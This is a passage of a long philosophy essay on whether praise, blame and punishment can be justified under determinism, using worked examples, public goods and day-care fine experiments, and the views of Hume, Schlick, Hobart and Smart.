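# Praise, Blame and Punishment under Determinism: Can Shaping Values Justify Holding People Responsible?

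## Determinism, desert and the kinds of responsibility at issue

A person is morally responsible for something they did when others may properly praise or blame them for it. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every later event, including people's choices. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether moral responsibility and determinism are compatible. One recurring idea is that praise, blame and punishment are themselves causes, because they change what people value and expect of one another, and people choose on the basis of those values and expectations. Several theories of responsibility build on this fact. Critics reply that it explains only why holding people responsible is useful.

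Martin promised his colleague Ruth that he would check the budget of their joint grant application by Thursday evening. He remembered the promise and nothing prevented him from keeping it, but on Thursday he went to a football match instead because he wanted to see it. The application went in with an error, and on Friday Ruth told him that he had broken his word and let her down. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century earlier, together with the laws of nature, had already settled that Martin would go to the match. The dispute is about what, if anything, could then justify Ruth's reproach.

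She might defend her reproach by saying that he deserved it, since he knew what he had promised, or that it will make him more careful with his next promise. Determinism seems to undermine the first defence but not the second. Much of the debate is about whether either impression is correct.

### Determinism and fatalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the thesis more exactly. It holds that the world has a definite state at each time, that its laws hold everywhere and always, and that the state at one time together with the laws logically entails the state at every later time. Determinism does not require that anyone could predict the future, and predicting chaotic systems may be impossible in practice even where the laws are deterministic. Physicists have not settled whether our world is deterministic. Many read quantum mechanics as a theory of irreducible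 chance, but some interpretations are deterministic, including the many-worlds view and the theory David Bohm published in 1952. The answer may matter less for Martin than one would expect, because he would be no more responsible for his trip to the match if it were a product of chance than if causal laws had produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* makes this point about conduct in general.

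Fatalism, unlike determinism, is the thesis that certain events, or all of them, will happen no matter what anyone does. In *de Fato* (44 BC), Cicero records an argument for it that the Greeks called the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, even if you call one. So there is no point in calling a doctor. Chrysippus, a leading Stoic and himself a determinist, answered that calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering, and that you recover because you call. It follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, that even if earlier causes guarantee that a patient will recover, it can still be true that she would die without treatment.

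Likewise, determinism does not imply that Martin would have gone to the match whatever he cared about. He went because he wanted to see it more than he minded letting Ruth down, and if he had minded more, he would have stayed at his desk. The determinist adds only that what he cared about, and what he didn't, had causes too. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer because he sees that the game is on, feels a bit thirsty and remembers other pleasant Saturdays. Described that way, the causes look like his reasons for going. The state of the world in 1900 seems much more alien, but it entails Ted getting a beer only by entailing everything else, including his thirst.

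John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, thought that the word "necessity" had misled people about human action. Starvation and poison both cause death, but an antidote can sometimes prevent death by poison. Mill argued that human actions are like the poisoning because, except in some cases of mania, no single motive rules a person so completely that another could not counteract it. He said the same about character. The followers of the social reformer Robert Owen held that a man's character is formed for him and not by him, so it is useless for him to wish it were different. Mill replied that the wish is one of the circumstances that form his character. He granted that the wish also has causes and named two: experience of the painful consequences of the character one has had, and some strong feeling of admiration or aspiration. Being reproached by a colleague is a mild example of the first.

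The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* (2002) uses the word "fatalism" in a second sense, for the view that we are powerless to do anything other than what we do, and lists determinism among the grounds people have offered for it. Chrysippus's reply does not address that view. The Stoics denied that we are free to choose between opposite actions, but held that our actions can still be effective.

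### Why sanctions can work, and what that leaves open

A sanction here is any response meant to be welcome or unwelcome to the person who acted, from a word of praise or reproach to a prison sentence. If we set fatalism aside, sanctions could work in a deterministic world by changing what people value and what they expect to happen, since their choices depend on both. Ruth's reproach can change both for Martin, who learns that she minds more than he had supposed and finds that he dislikes having disappointed her. The next time he weighs a promise against a football match, he will weigh them differently and may choose differently. This explanation doesn't require any of his choices to be uncaused.

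Holding people responsible in order to shape their values works only if their choices depend on their motives. David Hume argued in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that all laws rest on rewards and punishments, and so presuppose that these have a "regular and uniform influence on the mind". An influence of that kind is a cause. If people's choices did not depend on their motives, legislators could not influence them with threats or rewards. The argument does not require strict determinism, though, since a reliable influence would be enough.

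None of this shows that a sanction is justified. Suppose that Martin is touchy and criticism makes him less dependable. Their colleague Paul has broken no promise, but he would become even more dependable if Ruth scolded him for something he had not done. If only effects on future conduct mattered, she should flatter Martin and scold Paul. Yet she has a complaint only against Martin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to the utilitarian view that blame is justified by its social benefits. On that view, a person seems to deserve criticism only as a cracked mug does. It is useful for everyone to know about the crack, but nobody would call the mug blameworthy. Defenders of the forward-looking approach have answers to such cases, but they have to appeal to more than the fact that blame influences conduct.

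Cicero reports an ancient argument that if everything happens by fate, the causes of our appetites do not lie with us, and neither do the actions that follow from them. All praise, blame, honours and punishments would therefore be unjust. Completely refuting the idle argument and showing that punishment always changes conduct would not answer this charge of injustice. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, a modern relative, starts from the premise that neither the remote past nor the laws of nature are up to us.

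### Bad acts, bad character and accountability

"Responsible" has several senses, and determinism does not threaten them all equally. In the weakest sense, being responsible for something means only having caused it. Caruso and Pereboom, in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, give the example of an infant who is responsible for ruining a shirt by being sick on it. A hurricane can be responsible for a flood in the same way.

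Three further judgements are easy to confuse. The first is that an act was bad. Breaking the promise to Ruth was bad, and would still have been wrong if Martin had done it in a wholly uncharacteristic daze. Hume held that an action may be blameable and contrary to every rule of morality, yet the person is not answerable for it if it came from nothing lasting in him. On his account, people blame hasty acts less than deliberate ones because a hasty temper operates only at intervals and does not infect the whole character.

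Another judgement is that the act shows something about the person, such as that Martin does not much care whether others can rely on him. Philosophers call this attributability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Gary Watson regarded it as a serious form of moral appraisal because such acts reveal an agent's "fundamental evaluative orientation". Determinism gives little reason to abandon this kind of judgement. Caruso and Pereboom cite Albert Einstein, who said in a 1929 interview that he claimed credit for nothing because forces beyond his control had determined everything. We can accept this and still call him an exceptionally original thinker. Similarly, we can call Martin unreliable without deciding what he deserves.

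Holding Martin accountable goes further than attributing an act to him. It treats him as a fit target of demands, blame and sanctions, so that Ruth may require him to keep his word and respond adversely if he does not. Watson argued that because accountability involves adverse treatment, it raises a question of fairness that attribution alone does not. If a man's upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to develop respect for other people, his actions may show exactly what he is like, but it may still be unfair to sanction him for them. Attributionists, including T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, dispute this. They hold that it is enough for blame that an act reflects the agent's own judgements about what matters.

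Some philosophers add another kind of responsibility, answerability, which is openness to questions such as "Why did you decide to do that?" Ruth can ask Martin that question, and ask him to reconsider his priorities, without supposing that he deserves to suffer. Caruso and Pereboom deny that anyone deserves blame in the deepest sense, but they accept answerability. They think the dispute is over accountability, when it includes the claim that the wrongdoer deserves the hard treatment in that sense.

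### Desert and the main positions

Ruth's two defences of her reproach belong to two general types of justification. A backward-looking justification appeals to what the person did and centres on desert. A forward-looking justification appeals to the response's expected effects, such as better conduct, protection for others or a repaired friendship.

To deserve praise, blame or punishment in the basic sense is to deserve it simply because of what one did, whatever good or harm the response does. Derk Pereboom's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) adopts, adds that the agent must have understood the act's moral status and that the desert cannot be derived from good consequences or a contract. The same entry illustrates the idea with an all-knowing judge who decides how to treat people after death, when no reward or penalty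 can do any further good or harm. If Martin should fare even slightly worse before this judge than someone who kept a similar promise, only basic desert could explain why.

Desert can also be non-basic. When Ruth says "you deserved that", her statement may be true under the rules of a practice of blaming, while the practice itself is justified by its good effects. Caruso and Pereboom attribute such a view to Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas. Ruth's words alone don't show which kind of desert she has in mind, and people who blame one another seldom need to decide which they mean.

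Compatibilism is the view that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* describes Hume's statement of this view as the most influential. Incompatibilism is the view that if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible. Some incompatibilists also hold that determinism is false and that people do act freely and responsibly. This position is called libertarianism, and it is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name.

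Responsibility scepticism is the view that no one is responsible in the sense that would make them deserve blame or punishment for its own sake. Its older form, hard determinism, combined incompatibilism with the belief that determinism is true. It has few defenders today, largely because of quantum mechanics. Many current sceptics, including Pereboom, are hard incompatibilists. They argue that people lack basic desert responsibility whether or not determinism is true, because the kinds of chance that physics might allow would not give people the required control.

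These labels can make the parties look further apart than they are. Pereboom would let Ruth speak to Martin, because he thinks that calling a wrongdoer to account can protect people he might harm, reconcile him with those he has harmed and form his character. Determinism threatens none of these aims. A compatibilist who justifies blame wholly by its effects could agree with nearly all of this. The two may then differ only over whether calling people to account for these reasons amounts to holding them morally responsible, and whether it leaves a proper place for anger. So anyone who asserts or denies that responsibility is compatible with determinism should specify which kind they mean, since the dispute is sharpest over basic desert and there may be hardly any over answerability.

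### Praise, private blame, spoken blame and punishment

An argument that justifies one kind of response may not justify another. Praise is the easiest to defend. People praise buildings and loyal dogs without asking whether these could have done otherwise, and undeserved praise seldom wrongs its recipient in the way that undeserved blame does. Praise also usually requires more than decent behaviour, whereas even a minor wrong can earn blame. If Martin had checked the budget as he had promised, he would have had little claim to Ruth's admiration.

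Ruth might also have blamed Martin and said nothing. Private blame may consist of resentment, one of the emotions that P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, or of a lower opinion of him. It is hard to justify on a purely forward-looking theory, because a reproach that Martin never hears cannot change what he values. It might do some good indirectly, if Ruth grows cooler towards him and he notices, or if she stops relying on him. But people who resent a broken promise do not ordinarily think their resentment is appropriate only if it has an effect. Defenders of a theory built on influence must either show that such blame has a role in some wider practice or accept that much of it is unjustified.

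The forward-looking case fits spoken blame best. When Ruth blames Martin aloud, he learns what she expects and can explain, apologise or object. Blame also hurts, which is partly why philosophers demand a stronger justification for it than for praise. But the hurt is usually small, and a good chance of better conduct might outweigh it.

More is at stake with punishment, because it harms someone on purpose, and when a state imposes it, the harm may be years of a person's life. Caruso and Pereboom place the responses that basic desert would license on a scale from expressing resentment to severe retributive punishment. Someone who believes in basic desert can therefore give the same kind of reason at every point on the scale, though that reason may not support every penalty. Someone who justifies these responses by their effects has to make the case again at each point. They can consistently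 think that the prospect of a more reliable Martin justified a few sharp words on Friday morning, and deny that a similar prospect could justify locking anybody up.

Whether or not determinism is true, Ruth's words can influence Martin's values and, through them, his later choices. But small children and dogs can be influenced too, and people do not generally regard them as morally responsible. Does the fact that praise and blame can change what Martin does make him responsible for breaking his promise, or does it only make it useful to treat him as though he were?

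## How praise and blame change a determined choice

A sanction can change the consequences someone expects from an act, what they care about, or what they believe other people think wrong. One remark can do all three, and Ruth may be unable to tell which her reproach did, since in each case Martin checks the next budget on time. The difference matters when she is on leave and would never find out if he skipped the check, because fear of another reproach would then give him no reason to do it.

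### A worked example

In this invented example, Nora can take the last of the coffee she shares with her flatmate. Taking it is worth 10 to her and harms him by 8. She multiplies that harm by a weight, w, which measures how much she cares about it. At w = 1, she would mind his loss as much as her own. She takes the coffee whenever the score 10 − 8w is above zero. Her w is now 0.5, so the score is 10 − 4 = 6 and she takes it. Her rule involves no chance, so she will always make the same choice with the same weight in the same situation.

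Now suppose that Nora expects a sanction of 14 if her flatmate catches her, and thinks the probability of that is 0.5. The expected sanction is 7, so her score falls to 6 − 7 = −1 and she doesn't take the coffee. The probability still matters under determinism because, although earlier causes may already have settled whether he will walk in, Nora doesn't know what they settled. She cares about him no more than before. On a day when she is certain that he can't find out, the score returns to 6 and she takes the coffee.

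Unlike a sanction, a change in w can stop her even when nobody is watching, because any weight above 1.25 makes the score negative on its own (8 × 1.25 = 10). Suppose that each time she takes the coffee, her flatmate's reproach moves w a quarter of the way towards 2, so that the new weight is w + 0.25(2 − w). The first reproach raises w from 0.5 to 0.875, and the second raises it to about 1.16. The score is still positive, at about 0.75, so she takes the coffee again. The third reproach raises w to about 1.37, the score drops to about −0.94, and she stops. If her flatmate had never complained, she would have kept taking the coffee indefinitely under the same rule and starting weight. Both histories are fully determined, and they differ only because of the reproaches.

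Caring and fear of the consequences can also work together. After the first reproach, the score without a sanction is 3, so any expected sanction above 3 will deter her, whereas before the reproach it had to exceed 6.

Blame can also change a choice by giving information. Suppose Nora's weight had been 1.5 all along, but she thought her flatmate hardly drank coffee and put the harm at 4. Her score would have been 10 − (1.5 × 4) = 4. If he then told her that the harm was really 8, her score would fall to 10 − (1.5 × 8) = −2 and she would stop, although he had neither threatened her nor changed what she cared about. Merely telling her that other people think it wrong to finish the coffee would affect her choice only if she cared about their opinion, took it as evidence of harm, or expected them to act on it.

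The update rule makes the large assumption that Nora accepts her flatmate's standard as one to move towards. If she thought him a hypocrite, w might stay the same or fall. Whether real people respond to blame as she does is an empirical question.

### Conditioning and communication

Nora's rule has the same form as what psychologists call prediction-error learning. The learner compares what happens with what they expected, then shifts the expectation by a fraction of the difference. If someone expects an act to bring 10, but it brings only 2 after the row that follows, the error is −8. At a learning rate of a quarter, they will expect 8 next time. On this model, the learner learns nothing new from a sanction they fully expected. If the sanctions stop and the learner tries the act again, the old expectation gradually returns.

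Neuroscientists have linked the brain chemical dopamine to these errors, and have found that praise activates some of the same brain areas as food and money. But this research is about how people learn what rewards to expect, and does not show that their concern for others grows by the same rule.

Praise and blame come from people who mean something by them, so their effect may go beyond conditioning, in which people simply repeat what brought pleasant results and avoid what brought unpleasant ones. The idea that reward and punishment work by conditioning has been hugely influential, and *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares its place in psychology to that of gravity in physics. A toddler whose parents give him sweets for using the toilet could conclude that this is a good way to get sweets. He could also conclude that it must be the right thing to do, since his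 parents rewarded it.

To put the second inference in terms of probability, suppose Martin thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth regards a Thursday deadline as firm, and that she is four times as likely to reproach him if she does. If she reproaches him, he should raise that probability to 80%, however little the reproach hurts.

The two ways of learning often lead to the same behaviour, but Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, found a situation in which they do not. Suppose a dog's owner wants him to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds, and gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If he takes the biscuits as signs of what she wants, he will end up in the house. If he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he should keep walking forward for a biscuit and then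 back again, and never go in. An owner who thought of her dog as a biscuit-maximiser would avoid creating this loop. She could reward him only for arriving, or punish him enough for turning back.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched cartoon dogs take single steps and responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to treats. Thirty-six of the 39 gave feedback containing at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog could exploit. The researchers then gave 80 more people either a purely physical scale or a purely verbal one, and the two groups behaved alike. When a single dog appeared to improve over many days, people reduced their rewards for the intermediate steps, but not to zero.

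Three further studies, with 180 participants each, used computer programs that actually learned from the feedback. Some of these programs maximised reward, and others tried to infer what the teacher wanted. In one study the pupil appeared as a four-year-old boy called Alex, and participants had to use praise and scolding to get him to the bathroom without letting him cross a white carpet. Participants kept both types of pupil on the right path, but they were much more successful at getting the inferring pupils to the goal. They did not cut their rewards more for pupils that were exploiting them.

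This is good evidence about what people intend when they praise and scold, but weaker evidence about how praise and scolding affect those who receive them, because the pupils were simulated. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, address the recipient's side more directly. They found that people look for the message behind a punishment, and expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as one that hurts. But this finding is partly about what people expect of punishment rather than its actual effects.

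Research on praise supports the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Meyer and others on the praise/criticism paradox. Learners took praise well and criticism badly if they believed that the teacher did not know their ability. If they believed that the teacher did know, the pattern reversed. Presumably, when someone who knows what you can do warmly praises an ordinary result, it suggests that she expected less of you. If Ruth congratulated Martin effusively on adding up a column of figures, he might reasonably feel insulted.

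Conditioning still explains a good deal. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (2024), a study of feedback on Reddit, reviews earlier research that found positive reinforcement effective in workplaces, schools, families and athletic training. Its effect may depend on how closely the reward is tied to the behaviour, how quickly it follows, and whether the recipient has already had plenty of it. Praise can also influence bystanders, who may imitate conduct they see others rewarded for.

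Outside the laboratory, people seldom give one another rewards alone. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one taught the other through written messages. Teachers used evaluations such as praise in 63% of the rounds, descriptions of what was good or bad in 34%, and direct instructions in only 6%. They tended to begin with descriptions that corrected particular mistakes and move on to evaluation as their pupils improved. Similarly, Ruth told Martin both what he had done and that she minded.

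### Peer punishment in cooperation games

Economists have studied informal sanctions mainly through public goods games, in which the group earns the most if everyone contributes but each player earns more by keeping their own money. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes a version played by 112 students in Zurich. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all of them contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. A player who kept everything while the others contributed everything earned 44 and left them with 24 each.

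The choice is much like Nora's. A player who keeps one token gains 0.6, and the other three lose a total of 1.2, so a player who followed Nora's rule would contribute only if w were above 0.5.

The students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute, and ten in which they could also see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce another member's earnings. Some met new group members every round and others stayed in the same group. A purely selfish player would never punish, since it cost money and, in the changing groups, could not benefit the punisher later. But many players did, most heavily punishing those who had contributed furthest below the average. In Fehr and Gaechter (2003), *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, the same economists attribute such punishment to negative emotions towards those who do not cooperate.

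The average contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it in the changing groups, and 7.5 and 17.0 in the fixed groups. When the researchers introduced punishment halfway through a session, contributions jumped in the very next round, before anyone had been punished, which suggests that the players were responding to the punishment they expected. Actual punishment also had an effect. In the fixed groups, players who were punished for contributing less than all their tokens raised their contribution in the next round 89% of the time.

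Later work supports the finding that peer sanctions can sustain cooperation. In a 2006 experiment with 84 participants, groups whose members could reward cooperators and punish defectors outgrew and outperformed groups without sanctions. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories. Five met every preset criterion for a successful replication, and the other two produced weaker results in the same direction.

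But more cooperation does not always leave people better off, because punishment uses up resources on both sides. Even in Zurich, groups at first earned less with punishment than without it, and earned more only in later rounds. Alsobay and Rand (2025) examined this on a much larger scale in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varying 14 features of the game across 360 conditions and collecting 147,618 decisions from 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss. Anyone who justifies blame by its consequences has to count these costs as well as the improvement in behavior.

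### Retaliation and distrust

People do not always take punishment as a reason to do better. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play a very similar game, always in fixed groups. Without punishment, the average contribution in each city lay between 4.9 and 11.5 tokens out of 20. With punishment, the averages varied far more. The average rose from 9.3 to 18.0 in Boston and from 11.5 to 17.7 in Copenhagen, but went from 10.0 to 9.9 in Muscat and from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens. Punishment raised contributions by a statistically detectable amount in 11 of the cities but not in the other five.

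The main reason was what the researchers call antisocial punishment, meaning punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. It occurred everywhere, but in some cities students punished generous players about as harshly as free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Much of it looks like revenge. Players did not know who had punished them, but those who had just been punished spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round, perhaps because they guessed that cooperators were responsible. Players may also have had other motives, such as competitiveness or resentment of people whose generosity made others look bad.

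Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. These are correlations between countries, and the student participants did not represent their countries' populations. Still, losing the same number of tokens evidently meant different things in different places. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that participants in different places may have differed in how ashamed they felt when others punished them for giving little. They also cite evidence that low contributors can respond to signs of disapproval that cost them no money.

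Alam and Rai (2025) tested the role of the punisher's motives more directly in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*. They ran nine games and judgement experiments on punishment by third parties, people the offence did not harm. When these third parties could profit from punishing, cooperation became less stable. According to the paper's preprint, it fell at once and stayed lower even when the researchers arranged the punishments to support cooperation. In surveys described in *Incentivizing Punishment Collapses Cooperation* (2025), people saw paid punishers as less trustworthy and the games as more about making money than about fairness.

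An account based only on expected cost does not easily explain this result. It implies that a player should care about how large and how likely a fine is, regardless of who profits from it. If the player also treats the fine as a judgement on what they did, it makes sense that the fine would influence them less once the judge had something to gain. Similarly, Martin would have less reason to take Ruth's reproach seriously if he knew that the department paid her a bonus for each colleague she caught out.

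### Fines for late parents

People can also infer from a sanction that an act matters less than they thought. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay with them. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, began fining parents 10 shekels per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. For comparison, the monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

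The six centres averaged about 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, about 16 while it was in force, and about 19 in the last four weeks, after they had dropped it. In the four centres that never had a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8 over the same period.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine changed what parents knew. The parents' contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so those who were often late had to consider an unknown and possibly serious response, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. Once the centres introduced the fine, parents had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. In Nora's terms, the centres meant to add a cost but instead replaced a large feared cost with a small certain one.

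Another explanation is that the fine worked like a price and turned the extra care into a commodity. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe this explanation as intuitively powerful in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* Parents who had felt they were imposing on the teacher could now feel they were buying a service. The two explanations differ over whether the parents had become less afraid or less ashamed, but they are hard to separate with these data because both predict more lateness and both can explain why it persisted after the fine was removed.

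The result concerns a small fine for a minor fault, and Gneezy and Rustichini grant that a very large fine would probably have got everyone there on time. They found the same pattern in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), which followed ten centres for 18 weeks and recorded each family's lateness. Late arrivals rose in the six centres with a fine and rose further after the centres removed it. The increase was larger among families who had often been late to begin with. The evidence would be stronger if a separate team had repeated the field study, but the second set of data makes it unlikely that the first was a fluke.

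### Compliance and lasting change in values

To tell whether a sanction has changed someone's values, we would have to observe them after the sanctions had ended, when they believed nobody could hold their conduct against them. The Zurich games come fairly close to these conditions, because the players were anonymous and the researchers announced when punishment would no longer be possible. Contributions dropped as soon as punishment ended, and by the final round without it, three quarters of the players in the groups whose membership changed were contributing nothing.

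Some of the fixed groups played ten rounds with punishment before playing without it, while others played without it first. If punishment had taught people to care more about their group, those who had already experienced it should have contributed more when playing without it. Averaging the group figures that Fehr and Gächter report gives about 7.4 tokens for the groups that had experienced punishment and 7.6 for those that had not. The changing groups show no benefit either. Two sessions that began with punishment later averaged 2.7 and 4.0 tokens without it, while the session that began without punishment averaged 4.5. The number of groups is small, but these results show no sign of a lasting effect.

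The drop in contributions when punishment ended shows that ten rounds of punishment had not made most players willing to contribute regardless of what the others did. It does not quite prove that the players' values stayed the same. Fehr and Gächter think many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute to some extent if others do. Such a person might have come to care more about the group and still have stopped contributing because she expected everyone else to stop.

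At the day-care centres, lateness increased under the fine and stayed higher after the fine was removed. A lasting change in conduct need not come from a change in values. If parents had learned from the fine that lateness had no serious consequences, they would still know this once it was gone. Good conduct can also persist because of something a person has learned. If Martin keeps every deadline for a year after Ruth's reproach, he may have come to care more about her, or he may always have cared and only now know that she plans her week around his promises.

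The most direct evidence on what people care about comes from research on motivation. Ho and colleagues summarise experiments by Deci, Ryan and others on people who were already interested in an activity for its own sake. Positive feedback reduced that interest when people interpreted it as an attempt to control them, and increased it when they interpreted it as information about their competence. So praise can apparently change what someone wants to do. But enjoying an activity differs greatly from caring about the harm one does to others, so we cannot assume that blame affects moral concern in the same way.

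The experiments therefore give strong evidence that sanctions influence conduct, but much weaker evidence that they improve people's values. This may be partly because the games leave out most of what happened between Ruth and Martin. The students in Zurich did not know one another's names, could not explain themselves or apologise, and went home after two hours, whereas Martin has to see Ruth again on Monday. Her few words may well do more to change what he cares about than a stranger deducting tokens would, but these experiments did not measure the effect of a reproach between people who know each other.

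## The early theory that responsibility is susceptibility to influence

Several philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century thought that being responsible for an action means being someone whose behavior praise or blame can change. On their view, Martin is responsible for breaking his promise because blaming him could make him behave better. Determinism does not threaten this kind of responsibility, which requires people's conduct to have causes. The theory has trouble with cases where blame would improve the behavior of someone who does not seem responsible, or would not improve the behavior of someone who does.

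### Hobart on why responsibility needs causes

Dickinson Miller, an American philosopher who wrote as R. E. Hobart, argued that responsibility requires causes. *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (Hobart, 1934) begins with self-reproaches such as "How thoughtless!" and "How selfish!", which trace an act to something in the speaker's character. If Martin's decision to go to the match had come from none of his wishes, habits or loyalties, it would reveal nothing about him. It would be as though a demon had put the decision in his mind, or his legs had carried him to the stadium against his wishes. Hobart concludes that so far as a choice is undetermined, it isn't the person's own and nobody can blame him for it.

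Karl Popper found it absurd to suppose that nothing lies between determinism and pure chance, and philosophers today often allow for causes that only make a choice probable. But Hobart claimed that any element of chance in a choice reduces the agent's responsibility, without claiming that determinism is true. A libertarian still has to explain how chance could increase responsibility.

He also answered the objection that Martin can't be to blame because heredity and upbringing made him what he is. The earth bears apples by bearing trees, but the trees still bear the apples. In the same way, the past produced Martin, but Martin still produced the broken promise.

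Hobart thought that to blame someone is to describe him with disapproval as a source of bad acts, so he did not treat blame as merely a way to influence people. He justified punishment, however, purely by its effectiveness, and only if the suffering would improve the offender's conduct or other people's and unjust conditions had not driven the offender to the crime.

### Schlick's test

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers hostile to metaphysics, had already gone further in chapter 7 of *Problems of Ethics* (1930). He called the endless debate about free will one of the greatest scandals of philosophy, and blamed it on a confusion between two kinds of law. A state uses its laws to tell people what to do, and threatens them because they may want to do something else. Laws of nature only describe what happens. Celestial mechanics, for example, describes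 how the planets move, and nobody thinks it orders them to move that way (Bonicalzi, 2024, *Free Will*). Likewise, a psychological law that describes how a person's wishes lead to their choices does not force them to do anything. Schlick thought that people are compelled when something prevents them from acting on their own desires, and that responsibility requires only the absence of such compulsion.

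Schlick identified the person responsible for an act by asking whom we should punish or reward for it. He thought retaliation barbaric and regarded punishment as an "educative measure" that gives the wrongdoer a motive not to repeat the act and others a motive not to copy it. The responsible person is therefore "the one upon whom the motive must have acted". Schlick set aside remote causes, such as a great-grandparent who may have passed on the vicious tendencies behind a crime, because we can't measure their contribution and usually can't reach them.

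He never condensed this into a definition, but his critic Campbell (1951) did so for him in *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* By that definition, someone is responsible for an act if reward and punishment can change the motives behind it for the better in future.

### How the theory derives the ordinary excuses

One attraction of the theory is that it seems to explain why we accept the excuses we do. Suppose a pharmacist, Irene, hands a stranger a bottle of morphine she should have kept locked up. Under the theory, we identify her motive and ask whether a sanction could change it in a way that makes similar acts less likely.

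If a robber was pointing a pistol at the pharmacist, she acted from fear of death. No penalty her employer could threaten would outweigh that fear, and nobody wants to make pharmacists less afraid of being shot. But a sanction might change the robber's motives, so Schlick would blame him instead.

Now suppose there was no robber and the supplier had labelled the morphine as cough syrup. Irene's motives were fine, and making her more afraid of giving out morphine would have changed nothing, because she didn't know she was giving it out. But if the bottle looked odd and she didn't bother to check it, a reproach could make her more careful. The theory thus explains why ignorance usually excuses people, but not when it results from carelessness. Hobart similarly says that someone who knocks something over by accident may still be responsible for a habit of carelessness.

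Finally, suppose Irene was in a psychotic state in which promises and threats meant nothing to her. Schlick thought we are reluctant to punish people in this state because punishing them would be futile. But he held people responsible for crimes they commit under the influence of a drug they took voluntarily. His theory can explain this too, since the prospect of punishment could have influenced their decision to take the drug.

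This derivation has a gap, because Schlick also wanted punishment to deter other people. Punishing Irene for what she did while psychotic would not reform her, but it might deter a sane pharmacist hoping to fake psychosis. H. L. A. Hart later made this objection to Jeremy Bentham's older version of the argument. To derive the excuses, the theory has to count only the effects on the person who receives the sanction.

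### The stupid boy and the lazy boy

The British philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith applied the same idea to character. In *Ethics* (1954), he suggested that moral traits are the ones that praise and blame can strengthen or weaken. That would explain why we punish idle boys but not stupid ones, and thieves but not kleptomaniacs.

J. J. C. Smart developed the schoolroom example in his 1961 paper *Free Will, Praise and Blame*. Two boys have not done their homework, one because he is stupid and the other because he is lazy. Threats and promises make no difference to the stupid boy, but they may get the lazy boy to work. Heredity and environment may fully explain both failures, but the schoolmaster's threats are part of the boys' environment, so there is a point in holding the lazy boy responsible. In terms of Nora's coffee decision, a penalty lowers the score of not doing the homework, which can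 change the lazy boy's choice but doesn't help a boy who is unable to do the work.

Smart also distinguished two senses of praise. In one sense, praise is the opposite of dispraise, and both are forms of grading. We can grade someone's looks or mathematical talent without thinking them responsible for it, and a teacher can say that the stupid boy's arithmetic is poor. In the other sense, praise is the opposite of blame and is appropriate only if the person is responsible. Smart thought that ordinary blame usually combines a low grade with the idea, which he considered confused, that the wrongdoer could have risen above every cause acting on him.

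He would therefore give up judging people in this way, and the self-righteousness that comes with it. His example was a rich man in nineteenth-century England who thinks his starving rivals are at fault because they had the same opportunities as he did. Smart thought such a man would be less callous if he remembered that heredity and environment had made him and his rivals what they were. Smart would still grade people's conduct and character, and he would keep sanctions where they do good. If Ruth followed his advice, she would still tell Martin that he had behaved badly and must not do it again, but she would not look down on him as though her own reliability were entirely her own doing.

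A quality can also be good without being worth praising. Klampfer (2014), in *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility*, traces this point to Henry Sidgwick, who held that utilitarians should give praise according to how useful the praise is, rather than how useful the quality is. For example, parents' love for their children is very useful, but most parents would love their children without being praised for it.

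### Could Martin have done otherwise?

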